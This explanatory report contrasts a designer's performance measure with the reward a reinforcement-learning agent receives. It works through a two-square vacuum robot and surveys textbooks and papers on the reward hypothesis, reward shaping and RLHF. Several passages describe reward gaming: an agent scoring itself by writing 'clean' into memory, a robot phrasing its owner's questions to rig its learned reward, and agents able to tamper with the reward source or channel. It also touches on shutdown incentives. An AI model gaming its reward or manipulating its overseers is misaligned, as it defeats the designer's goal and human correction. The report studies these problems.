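# The designer's performance measure and the reward a learning agent receives

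## Background: agents, performance measures and reinforcement learning

In artificial intelligence, a performance measure is the standard a designer uses to judge an agent's effects on the world. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves by trial and error, the agent receives a number called a reward at each step. The two are easy to confuse because designers usually choose rewards so that high reward goes with good performance. Unlike the performance measure, which is an abstract standard with no location and cannot break, a reward must be produced by a sensor, a program or a person and carried to the agent through some channel. The source or the channel may fail, and the agent may be able to tamper with either.

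Much of the vocabulary comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2021), a textbook now in its fourth edition that more than 1,400 schools have used. Russell and Norvig organise the field around the agent. Since the first edition in 1995, they have changed their account of the performance measure in ways that bear on how it differs from reward.

### Agents and environments

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot may use cameras and motors, and a software agent receives and sends files and network packets. The definition is deliberately broad and includes even a pocket calculator, though calling a calculator an agent does little to help us understand it. The environment could be the entire universe, but in practice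 designers mean the part whose state they care about, which affects what the agent perceives and which the agent's actions can change.

A percept is what an agent's sensors pick up at a given moment, and the percept sequence is the full history of percepts. The agent's next action can depend only on its built-in knowledge and that history. A designer's standard of success can therefore influence the agent's choices only if someone builds a version of it into the agent beforehand or information about it comes in later through the sensors.

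Russell and Norvig also separate the agent function, an abstract mapping from every possible percept sequence to an action, from the agent program, the code that implements it. Nobody could store the function as a table. For an automated taxi with a single camera, one hour of driving would need more than 10^600,000,000,000 entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. So a designer has to find a small program that behaves as the table would. Quite different programs can do that, and only some of them contain an explicit standard of success. Reinforcement learning researchers use the word "policy" for the part of a system that selects actions based on what it has observed.

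This report's running example is a small variant of the book's toy case, a robot vacuum cleaner in a room of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The robot starts at A, and both squares are dirty. At each step it can suck, move left, move right or do nothing. Its percept contains only which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so from A it cannot tell whether B is dirty. Sucking always cleans the current square, clean squares stay clean, and a run lasts ten steps.

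### The performance measure

As the robot acts, the room passes through a sequence of states s₁, s₂, …, s_T. The agent has done well if the sequence is desirable. A performance measure M is a rule that assigns a number to any such sequence of environment states, as a measure of its value. Russell and Norvig call this a consequentialist notion because it evaluates behaviour by its consequences. On this account, machines have no wishes of their own, so M exists, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or of the people who will use the machine.

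For the two-square robot, let M give one point for each clean square after each of the ten steps. The quickest way to clean the room goes as follows.

| Step | Action | Square A afterwards | Square B afterwards | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suck | clean | dirty | 1 |
| 2 | Move right | clean | dirty | 1 |
| 3 | Suck | clean | clean | 2 |
| 4 to 10 | Do nothing | clean | clean | 2 each |

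The total is 1 + 1 + 8×2 = 18, the highest possible score. The robot can clean only the square it stands in, so it needs at least three steps (suck, move, suck) to clean both squares and can earn at most one point on each of the first two. A robot that moves to B and cleans it before returning to clean A scores 16. One that cleans A and stops scores 10, and one that never sucks scores 0.

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for each possible percept sequence, chooses the action with the highest expected value of M, given those percepts and its prior knowledge. Rationality therefore depends on the measure, the prior knowledge, the available actions and the percepts so far, and a change in any of them can turn a rational agent into an irrational one. The simplest program for the vacuum world sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. In the ten-step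 room it also scores 18, because M does not penalize movement and the robot loses nothing by shuttling between two clean squares after the third step. If the designer subtracts one point per move and leaves both programs unchanged, the shuttling robot makes eight moves and scores 10, while the robot that stops after step 3 moves once and scores 17.

The definition also refers to "expected" performance because a rational choice can turn out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls off a passing airliner. Crossing was not irrational. A low score on M can come from bad luck, missing information or a fault in the objective someone gave the agent, and an observer who sees only the score cannot tell these apart.

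Writing down a good M is hard even in small cases. The book's general advice is to define the measure by what one wants in the environment rather than by how one thinks the agent ought to behave. A vacuum cleaner that earns points for dirt collected can dump the dirt out and collect it again. The timing of the measurement matters too. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, point out that a score taken after the first hour of the day favours agents that start fast and then do little. Two cleaners can also produce the same average cleanliness, one by mediocre work all day and the other by energetic work between long breaks. M as defined for the robot gives both the same score. A designer who prefers steadiness needs a different M, perhaps one that penalises the worst stretch of the whole sequence, which no sum of points for the separate steps would capture.

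An automated taxi's goals include reaching the right destination, low fuel use, short trips, few traffic violations, safety, passenger comfort and profit. Some of these conflict. For example, a taxi with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage. M must specify how much each goal counts relative to the others, which the designer may not know.

### Why the agent's own opinion does not count

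The definition refers to environment states. The third edition's version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, emphasizes this: "Notice that we said environment states, not agent states." The chapter argues that if success were defined by the agent's own opinion of its performance, an agent could become perfectly rational by deluding itself that its performance was perfect. It compares this to people who decide they never wanted a Nobel Prize after failing to get one.

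Suppose, for example, that the designer scored the two-square robot by its memory, giving one point per step for each square the memory lists as clean. A program that writes "A clean, B clean" into memory on the first step and then sits still would collect 20 points in ten steps. That is two more than the best possible cleaning could earn, because cleaning the squares takes longer than writing to memory. The room would stay dirty and M would be 0. A capable agent scored this way would have no reason to clean, and a more capable one would find the shortcut sooner.

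The first edition reached the same rule by a slightly different argument. Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how happy it was with its own performance, but noted that some agents could not answer and others would fool themselves. They concluded that outside observers have to set an objective standard. The fourth edition keeps the definition in terms of environment states but drops the passage on self-delusion from the chapter. This is a small loss, because the passage gives the reason for the definition.

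The rule excludes the agent's judgment of its own performance, but it allows facts about the agent's body. Russell and Norvig suggest a penalty for the electricity a vacuum cleaner uses and the noise it makes, which are both effects on a world that includes the machine. M can likewise take into account whether the battery is flat, but it must not take the agent's belief that the battery is full as an input.

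### Whether the agent "sees" the measure

People often condense all this into the statement that the agent never sees the performance measure. The statement probably comes from Russell and Norvig's first edition. They leave the measure out of their skeleton agent program because an observer applies it from outside to judge behaviour, and they add in a footnote that an agent need not represent its goals internally at all. Their example of high performance without explicit knowledge of the measure is a routine for square roots. This is an odd choice, because the routine repeats Newton's method until the square of its answer is within 10^−15 of the input, and that stopping test is very nearly the standard by which anyone would judge the answer. A lookup table of square roots would have been a better example.

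Whether the statement is true depends on which of the two routes into the agent one has in mind.

An agent's percepts do not include an evaluation of its performance. The vacuum robot's percept gives a location and whether dirt is present there, but no running score. Even a much richer percept lacks an evaluation. Russell and Norvig observe that a chess program may receive a percept showing that it has checkmated its opponent, but nothing in the percept marks checkmate as a good thing. The program needs a standard for judging that, and the standard has to come from outside the percept.

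How much of the performance measure is built into an agent depends on its design. A simple reflex agent, such as the program that sucks when it perceives dirt and otherwise moves, has no representation of success. Its designer worked out beforehand which responses would score well and coded only those responses. In the book's words, the agent may do the right thing "but it doesn't know why". A goal-based agent also stores a description of the situations it should bring about, and searches for actions that lead to them. Goals are crude because they only divide outcomes into achieved and not achieved, while the many routes that reach a taxi's destination differ in speed, safety and price.

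A utility-based agent chooses actions using a utility function, which scores outcomes and which Russell and Norvig call "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". The agent predicts the possible outcomes of each action, weights each outcome's utility by its probability, and takes the action with the highest average, called the expected utility. If the utility function agrees with the designer's performance measure, an agent that maximises expected utility is rational by the designer's standard. Such an agent consults its own copy of the measure at every decision, so it is misleading to say that it never sees the measure.

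The robot's copy of M takes different input from M itself. M applies to the states the room goes through, while the robot's utility function applies to the states its model predicts. Suppose an engineer gives the two-square robot exactly the right function, one point per clean square per step, but also a false belief that B is already clean. The robot sucks once at A and stops, expecting two points on every step and 20 in all. It scores 10 because B stays dirty. A correct copy of the measure keeps the robot from pursuing the wrong objective, but it doesn't prevent failures caused by false beliefs about the world.

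Russell and Norvig report a result from decision theory that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function whose expected value it maximises. This theorem describes the agent's behaviour and leaves open what the agent contains. For example, the reflex vacuum program behaves this way in its room, but its code consists of three conditional statements, with no explicit utility function.

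So the common statement is defensible only in the narrow sense that an agent's percepts do not, as such, include its score on the designer's performance measure. Even this is harder to defend for learning agents, because they use some of their percepts as feedback.

### The critic and its fixed standard

Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four components. The performance element, which the earlier designs treated as the whole agent, selects actions. The learning element changes the performance element so that the agent does better in future. The problem generator proposes exploratory actions that look worse in the short run but that the agent may learn from. The critic compares what the agent perceives with a fixed performance standard and gives the learning element feedback.

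An agent can learn some things without a critic. A taxi that brakes on a wet road and records how quickly it slows down can improve its model of braking from percepts alone, because it can compare its prediction with the next observation. It cannot learn this way whether braking hard is desirable. To learn a rule of behaviour or a utility function, it needs information from the standard. In the third edition's example, a taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, the critic detects the shocking language of other drivers, and the learning element forms a rule against such turns.

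The book's most direct statement about reward comes in its other taxi example, in which passengers who have had a violent ride leave no tip. The taxi can perceive that the tip is missing, but as with the checkmated king, the percept alone doesn't show whether the outcome is good or bad. The external standard has to count it as a loss. "In a sense," Russell and Norvig write, "the performance standard distinguishes part of the incoming percept as a reward (or penalty)". They suggest that pain and hunger in animals work in the same way, as hard-wired standards that mark certain sensations as bad.

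On this account, reward is part of the agent's sensory input, together with a rule that sets its sign and size. It is therefore much narrower than the performance measure. The taxi's designer cares about pedestrians, traffic law and fuel as well as comfort. A tip mainly reflects how one passenger felt afterwards about the parts of the ride they noticed. A taxi could earn excellent tips by driving smoothly while running red lights unnoticed.

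Russell and Norvig insist that the performance standard stay fixed. They write that one should think of it as lying outside the agent, because the agent must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour. This applies the earlier warning about self-delusion to agents that learn. It is a requirement on the design, but nothing in the diagram of four components enforces it. The critic is one of those components, and it receives its evidence through the agent's sensors, so an agent that leaves the standard untouched may still be able to change the evidence the critic judges. Writers on reinforcement learning disagree about whether reward should be computed inside or outside the agent. The textbook gives some support to both views, since it places the standard outside the agent and the critic inside.

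### What the fourth edition changed

The first three editions of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defined the aim of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig no longer assume that the AI system has a fixed and known objective. The system may be uncertain about what the people it works for really want, so it has to learn what to maximise and act sensibly while it is still uncertain.

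The performance measure M may be unknown because the designer isn't sure how to write it down, or because the person whose preferences count isn't known in advance. For example, a taxi may pick up a stranger who might prefer a leisurely ride or a fast one, or a company may sell the same virtual assistant to a million customers. Either way, the agent can learn more about M by interacting with the designer or user. The task then always involves at least two agents, since someone else has the information that the machine lacks.

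The opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence* calls the older arrangement the standard model and explains why it worked for so long. Chess and shortest-path problems come with a built-in objective, and a researcher who specified the wrong objective in a laboratory could reset the system, correct the objective and try again. Neither condition holds for a system deployed in the world, and the more capable the system, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective. The chapter cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, and it proposes putting no definite purpose into the machine.

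This proposal changes the role of feedback. Suppose a taxi does not know that people dislike noise and decides to sound its horn continuously so that pedestrians can hear it coming. People cover their ears, swear, and perhaps cut the wires to the horn. Russell and Norvig argue that the taxi should treat these reactions as evidence and revise its utility function. An agent that does this has a reason to prefer accurate feedback, whereas an agent that merely counted curses as negative points would not.

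The revision changes what the agent knows, but M remains in the minds of the people concerned. The revision is also mostly still a proposal, even within the book. The opening chapter acknowledges that almost all AI research has used the standard model and that almost all the technical material in the edition reflects it. The exceptions it lists include a result that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. They also include assistance games, which are mathematical models in which a machine tries to achieve a human's objective without initially knowing what it is.

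### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step t in reinforcement learning, the environment is in a state sₜ. The agent's policy selects an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a single number, the reward rₜ₊₁. This cycle repeats until the episode ends, or indefinitely. The reward function, R, is the rule or mechanism that turns events into the number. The reward signal is the number actually delivered, which may differ from what the designer meant R to give.

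"State" has two meanings here. M applies to the actual states of the environment, but in much reinforcement learning, "state" means the information available to the policy. For the two-square robot, that information is its current location, whether there is dirt beneath it, and anything it remembers.

Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from the start is

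G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and with γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each clean square at every step, and it has just cleaned A while B is still dirty. Moving to B and standing still both bring a next reward of 1, because only A is clean. An agent with γ = 0 is therefore indifferent between them, even though moving can lead to a score of 18 and standing still to a score of 10. With any γ above zero, moving gives the larger sum, because the robot can clean B and earn the extra point one step later.

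A training algorithm is the procedure that uses rewards to change the policy. One large family, known as policy-gradient methods, adjusts the policy's numerical parameters θ directly. After an episode in which the policy took action a in state s and collected return G, the simplest version changes the parameters by

Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, α is a small step size, and b is a baseline, often the average return so far. The gradient term ∇ log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes action a more probable. The update therefore makes an action more likely if the return that follows it is above average and less likely if it is below.

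For example, a robot in a two-square world might choose only its first action at random. It sucks or moves right with equal probability, then cleans as fast as it can. Sucking first gives a return of 18 and moving first gives 16, so the baseline is set at their average, 17. The policy stores one preference number for each first action and converts the two numbers into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the sum. An episode that starts with sucking returns one point more than the baseline, so an update with α = 0.1 raises the probability of sucking from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. An episode that starts with moving returns one point less than the baseline, so the same update rule lowers the probability of moving from 50 per cent to about 47.5 per cent, which is an equal shift towards sucking. After enough episodes, the robot will nearly always suck first.

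Another family of methods learns to predict returns. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the robot is at B on step 3 and its current estimate for sucking there is 10. It sucks, receives a reward of 2, and estimates a return of 14 from the seven remaining steps. With no discounting the target is 16, so a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 10.6. The policy prefers actions with high estimates. Such an agent contains predictions of reward, which the policy-gradient robot need not.

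Neither dirt nor M appears in either update rule. Both rules take in numbers, and would do the same arithmetic if the numbers came from a faulty instrument or a random generator. Training conveys information about a clean floor only through the reward signal.

Suppose the two-square robot's reward at each step is the number of squares that a sensor covering the whole room reads as clean. This sensor is separate from the robot's own dirt detector, which covers only the square beneath it. When the sensor reads correctly, the quickest cleaning sequence produces rewards of 1, 1 and then 2 on each of the remaining eight steps. The undiscounted return is 18, the same as M. The return also equals M for every other sequence of actions, including 16 for visiting B first and 0 for never sucking, so a training algorithm that raises the return also raises M. This agreement depends on the sensor's accuracy,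 because R counts the squares that the sensor reads as clean, whether or not they are the clean squares that M counts.

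## Who computes the reward signal and what receives it

### Three meanings of "reward"

In the two-square example, "reward" can mean the rule (count the squares the room sensor reads as clean), the number received at a given step, or the goal the designer hopes to convey with that number (a clean room).

These meanings give different values when the sensor is noisy. Suppose A is clean and B is dirty, and the sensor mistakes a dirty square for a clean one a tenth of the time. M awards 1 point for this state. The robot usually receives 1, but a tenth of the time it receives 2. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the reward function as the average reward for taking a given action in a given state, which here is 0.9×1 + 0.1×2 = 1.1. When the sensor errs, M therefore awards 1, the reward function gives 1.1 and the robot receives 2.

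Because this definition averages whatever arrives, R includes the effects of any faults in the instrument. If the wire from the sensor breaks and delivers 0 at every step, R is 0 everywhere, and nothing in the equations marks that as an error. Calling it an error requires comparing R with the rule the designer had in mind, or with M.

Recent texts use "reward" in all three ways, and the agent does not always receive what they call the reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) defines the reward function as the immediate feedback signal from the environment, which gives the rule and the number the same name, and adds that this function defines the task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses separate symbols for the original reward that comes with an environment and the reward that a designer creates. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the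 "true reward function" is a performance measure that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is unknown to the agent. The agent optimises a "proxy reward function" instead, because the true one is too complex to write down exactly.

### Sutton and Barto's account

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook on reinforcement learning most later accounts follow, write that the reward signal defines the goal of the problem. The agent's only objective is to maximise the total reward it receives over the long run, so the designer must choose rewards that the agent can maximise only by achieving what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game.

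Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment, which puts the boundary well inside the body of a robot or an animal. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so does the circuit that computes its reward, even if that circuit sits in the same casing as the agent. They argue that the reward computation defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, but its knowledge may extend further. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

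The rule places the reward computation outside the agent, among the things the agent's actions may affect. Dirt on the floor is external in the same sense, and the robot removes it. The word "must" expresses a requirement on the design, much like Russell and Norvig's fixed standard for the critic.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that an agent receives over time. If this is true of a designer's performance measure, some reward function ranks behaviour exactly as the measure does. Otherwise, no reward function does, and even a perfect instrument for computing the reward cannot correct the mismatch.

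Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the hypothesis through a thought experiment. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind and translates it into a signal from which Bob, an agent, learns. They asked whether Alice can always find a reward function that conveys her task. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and ignore what came before. Alice's task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each form, they found tasks in finite environments that no Markov reward can express.

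In one of these tasks, Bob has to circle a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. A clockwise step is right only if Bob was already moving clockwise, and a Markov reward cannot depend on his earlier moves.

A smaller task of the same kind shows the contradiction. Suppose the robot shuttles between squares A and B and either vacuums or mops on each visit. The designer wants one square vacuumed and the other mopped, but doesn't mind which. Let m be the reward for mopping B and v the reward for vacuuming B.

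- "Vacuum A, mop B" must earn more than "vacuum both". These policies differ only at B, so m > v.
- "Mop A, vacuum B" must earn more than "mop both", so v > m.

No two numbers satisfy both conditions. The problem disappears if the state records what the robot did on its previous visit, because the reward can then depend on that earlier behavior. Abel and colleagues also proved that, for any finite environment and task, an efficient procedure can determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists and produce one if it does.

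Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries in which chance decides which history occurs. They prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms.

Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

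- **Completeness:** the preferences compare every pair of options.
- **Transitivity:** they contain no cycles.
- **Independence:** a preference between two options survives when one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third outcome.
- **Continuity:** for any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when two histories A and B are preceded by the same experience t. If u is the utility of a history and t·A means t followed by A, the axiom requires

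u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A shared beginning can reduce the difference between A and B but cannot reverse it. The designer in the vacuum-and-mop example violates this axiom, since mopping B is better than vacuuming it after the robot has vacuumed A, and worse after it has mopped A. When all five axioms hold, utility takes the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is a return like the one in the reinforcement learning loop, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

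Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists but may depend on the whole history. At each step, the scorer can deliver the change in the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the right total. For example, a designer who dislikes long dirty spells might measure a run by its longest one. The scorer can subtract a point each time the current spell sets a new record, but it has to remember the record. Bowling and colleagues point out that in general such a reward needs complete memory of the history, which a real agent or observer may not have.

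### Whose goal the hypothesis is about

Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals from objective goals. With subjective goals, the reward is part of the agent's observation, or the agent can compute it from that observation. With objective goals, a designer has a purpose in mind for a separate agent and supplies its reward. The designer's preferences are over histories of the designer's own observations, which may contain more than the agent's. The theorem applies in both settings. The two-square robot is an objective case, because its detector covers one square while the designer's sensor covers the room.

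Even the objective setting does not fully capture M, because M scores the states of the room, while the designer in the theorem ranks sequences of observations. If dirt under a rug never affects those observations, the designer's ranking cannot distinguish a clean floor from one with dirt under the rug, although M does.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should recognize what they give up when they write a goal as a reward function. The completeness axiom excludes goals involving values that a person considers incomparable, such as happiness and justice. The independence axiom excludes some attitudes to risk.

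Independence also excludes some goals with hard limits. Suppose a taxi's designer wants the highest expected profit per trip, provided that the expected number of traffic violations is at most one. Plan A earns 2 with one violation, and plan B earns 10 with two, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows its plan or stays in the garage, where it earns nothing and commits no violations. On average, A now earns 1 with half a violation, and B earns 5 with one violation. Both plans meet the limit, so the designer prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that constrained goals can fall outside the hypothesis.

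These limits hardly matter when the goal is a clean floor, because M in the two-square room satisfies all five axioms. But the theorem shows only that a suitable reward function exists. Someone still has to find that function and build an instrument that computes it, so the designer may fail to get a clean floor.

### Does the world return a reward?

Current teaching still follows the textbook. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) models an environment with two functions, one for transitions between states and one for rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) says that the reward function is fixed before training and cannot change between episodes.

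The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects that the world returns only states, and that the agent should compute the reward from them. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post that credits the argument to Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii, compares reward to colour. Photons exist in the world, but the brain constructs colour from the signals it receives. The post argues that an animal likewise has to infer its rewards from changes it observes in the world, so a model should put the reward mechanism inside the agent.

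In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) raises a similar concern about engineering. In Cart Pole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward is code that people wrote into the environment. The real world has no such code, so a robot working there receives no reward unless somebody builds an instrument to produce one.

As a claim about animals, the objection is compatible with the textbook. Sutton and Barto also compare reward to a signal generated inside the brain, and their "agent" is only the part of the animal that learns and decides. For agents that cannot see the full state, they have the environment return only observations and treat reward as a known function of those observations. So the disagreement is partly about how much of the machine to call the agent.

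Suppose an engineer moves the program that counts clean squares from the room's computer into the robot, so the room now returns the sensor's raw readings. This moves the boundary between room and robot in the diagram, but if the readings and the program are the same as before, so are the rewards, the updates and the behaviour.

The result is different if the robot has to use its own one-square detector and counts 1 at each step when its current square is clean. A robot that cleans A and stays there receives 10. A robot that cleans both squares as fast as possible receives 9: 1 at A, 0 on arriving at dirty B, and 1 on each of the remaining eight steps. Training therefore favours staying at A, although M gives that behaviour 10 and cleaning both squares 18. A robot that remembers which squares it has cleaned can count both and reach 18 again, but the reward then depends on its memory, which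 brings back the risk of self-delusion.

Some internal rewards cannot be written as functions of the outside world alone. Researchers sometimes encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for surprise, measured by the error in its predictions. The same event then earns a smaller reward the tenth time than the first, because the agent has learned to predict it. R(s, a) could reproduce these rewards only if the state included the agent's current predictions. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* questions whether surprise explains human curiosity, since the night sky has occupied scientists for millennia although it is highly predictable.

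Mathewson describes practical advantages of both external and internal rewards. An external reward lets researchers compare several agents against a single standard, which is impossible if each agent computes its own. With an internal reward, whoever builds the environment doesn't also have to design a reward. Mathewson also describes an arrangement in which the agent evaluates its own situation using a rule set by an outer process resembling evolution, so the agent cannot modify the rule during its lifetime. This satisfies both Goldberg, who wants the reward computed internally, and Sutton and Barto, who require that the agent be unable to change the rule.

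Who controls the rule that computes the reward matters more than where the rule runs, especially when an agent learns its reward function while acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* shows that such an agent may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. For example, a cleaning robot that asks its owner whether cleanliness or quiet matters more could phrase the question so that the owner chooses quiet, which is easier to provide. Moving the questionnaire to a separate computer would not help if the robot still wrote the questions. The paper calls a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise, and uninfluenceable if the process works by learning facts about the environment. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and the converse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough.

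Goldberg is right that a reward needs a mechanism to produce it, and drawing that mechanism as part of "the environment" can hide this. Drawing it inside the agent makes the mechanism easier to see but doesn't make it any safer. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan list the agent–environment boundary among the concepts the field still needs to clarify. They attribute the difficulty to the lack of a standard mathematical model of an agent.

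### Where the numbers come from

According to Mathewson, people supply rewards, directly or indirectly. The simplest method is to write a scoring program. DeepMind's Go program received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the end of the game. Go players do not all use the same rules for scoring a finished board, so the researchers had to choose a rule set. They adopted one that gives every position a computable score and agrees with most others except in rare cases.

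Designers often revise such programs after watching what an agent does. Sony's researchers first rewarded a racing agent for its progress round the track, but found that it would follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a collision. Their standard had always been a competitive driver, so they added a reward for overtaking to bring R closer to it.

For language models, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the model's answer. If the task is to write code, the verifier can run unit tests, which compare the code's output with known correct results, and return a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Code that passes every test may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

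Nobody can write such a program for a task like giving a kind and honest reply, so developers use a learned reward model. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person chooses, and fit a neural network to the choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, as an example of how a designer can construct a proxy reward. A common version assumes that a person chooses answer x over answer y with probability

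P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

where r is the network's score. Equal scores predict an even split, and an advantage of 2 predicts that about 88 per cent of choices will favour x. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices, and the network can then score answers that no person has read.

One reason to fit a model to human judgments is to smooth out their noise. But Mathewson notes that people disagree with each other and sometimes with their own judgment from the day before. If half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the fitted scores may show no preference for either, although every rater has one.

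### What receives the number

In policy-gradient training, whatever chooses the actions usually doesn't get the reward as input, though the phrase "the agent receives a reward" suggests that it does. Suppose a language model writes eight solutions to a programming problem, and the two that pass all the tests get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. With the average reward, 0.25, as the baseline, each passing solution counts for +0.75 in the update and each failing one for −0.25. The rewards change the model's parameters, but its input while writing contained only the problem and the text it had written so far.

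A second network often estimates the expected return, which serves as the baseline. The algorithm trains this network on the rewards, while the policy takes only its usual input. A policy based on Q-values uses predictions learned from past rewards, but it need not take the latest reward as input either.

Other policies do receive their past rewards as input. Suppose an agent plays several series of games on two slot machines, and the odds differ from one series to the next. Its designer can feed each payout back into the policy along with the previous action. After training, the policy can try both machines and settle on the better one, even though its parameters no longer change. For some goals this input is essential. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first gets a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its designer penalises variance in the total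 heavily enough, the best policy uses the first reward to choose the opposite value for the second, so that the total is always 1.

A planner chooses actions using predicted rewards. It has a model that estimates which state and reward will follow each action. Before acting, it compares possible sequences of actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted total reward. The delivered reward may train the model.

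| Design | Source of the reward | What receives the delivered number | What the choice of action depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot trained by policy gradient | Room sensor and counting program | Training algorithm | Current square, dirt and memory |
| Robot that learns Q-values | Room sensor and counting program | Training algorithm, which corrects the estimates | Estimated returns |
| Slot-machine player with reward as input | Game program | Training algorithm and policy | Past actions and past rewards |
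| Planner with a learned model | Sensor or program | Algorithm that trains the model | Predicted states and rewards |
| Language model trained by policy gradient | Unit tests or a learned reward model | Training algorithm | Prompt and text so far |

The entries for a language model change if a developer lets it run the tests while it works. The model can then read, for example, that three tests have failed. That report is an observation, and the reward is still the number computed afterwards, but the model can use the report to predict the reward almost perfectly. A model can also get information about reward from documents that describe how developers train such systems. A diagram of these connections cannot show whether a trained policy comes to want reward.

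Agents differ in whether they still need the reward signal after training. If an engineer unplugs the room sensor and stops all further learning, the policy-gradient robot keeps cleaning because its policy never took the sensor's number as input. The robot with Q-values also keeps cleaning, using its stored estimates, and the planner keeps using its predictions. But the slot-machine player, if it now reads 0 after every pull, can no longer distinguish a good machine from a bad one.

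## Why the reward and the performance measure come apart

With a perfect room sensor, the two-square robot's return equals M for every sequence of actions. Designers rarely match the reward to the performance measure this closely. Some choose a different reward on purpose because it makes the agent learn faster or behave better, while others leave something out of the reward without noticing.

### Shaping rewards

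Suppose the robot receives 10 when both squares become clean, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. A robot that starts by acting at random gets no feedback until it finishes the whole job by chance. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but these can change which behaviour has the highest return. For example, the designer might add 2 for each move between squares to stop the robot sitting still. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the quickest cleaning (suck, move, suck) returns 0.9×2 + 0.81×10 = 9.9, while shuttling between two dirty squares forever returns 2 + 0.9×2 + 0.81×2 + … = 20.

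Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe in every environment. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′, the designer adds the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The theorem is that a policy is optimal under the new reward if and only if it is optimal under the old one. To see why, add up the discounted extra terms over a run that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

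[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so the shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy. This requires Φ to be 0 once an episode has ended. In a run that never ends, Φ must be bounded and γ must be below 1.

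For the robot, let Φ be minus the number of dirty squares, so Φ is −2 at the start, −1 with one square clean and 0 when both are clean. If the robot cleans as quickly as possible, it now receives 0.9×(−1) + 2 = 1.1 for the first suck, 0.1 for the move and 11 for the last suck.

| Behaviour | Original return | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Suck, move, suck | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Move, suck, move, suck | 7.29 | 9.29 |
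| Do nothing forever | 0 | 2 |

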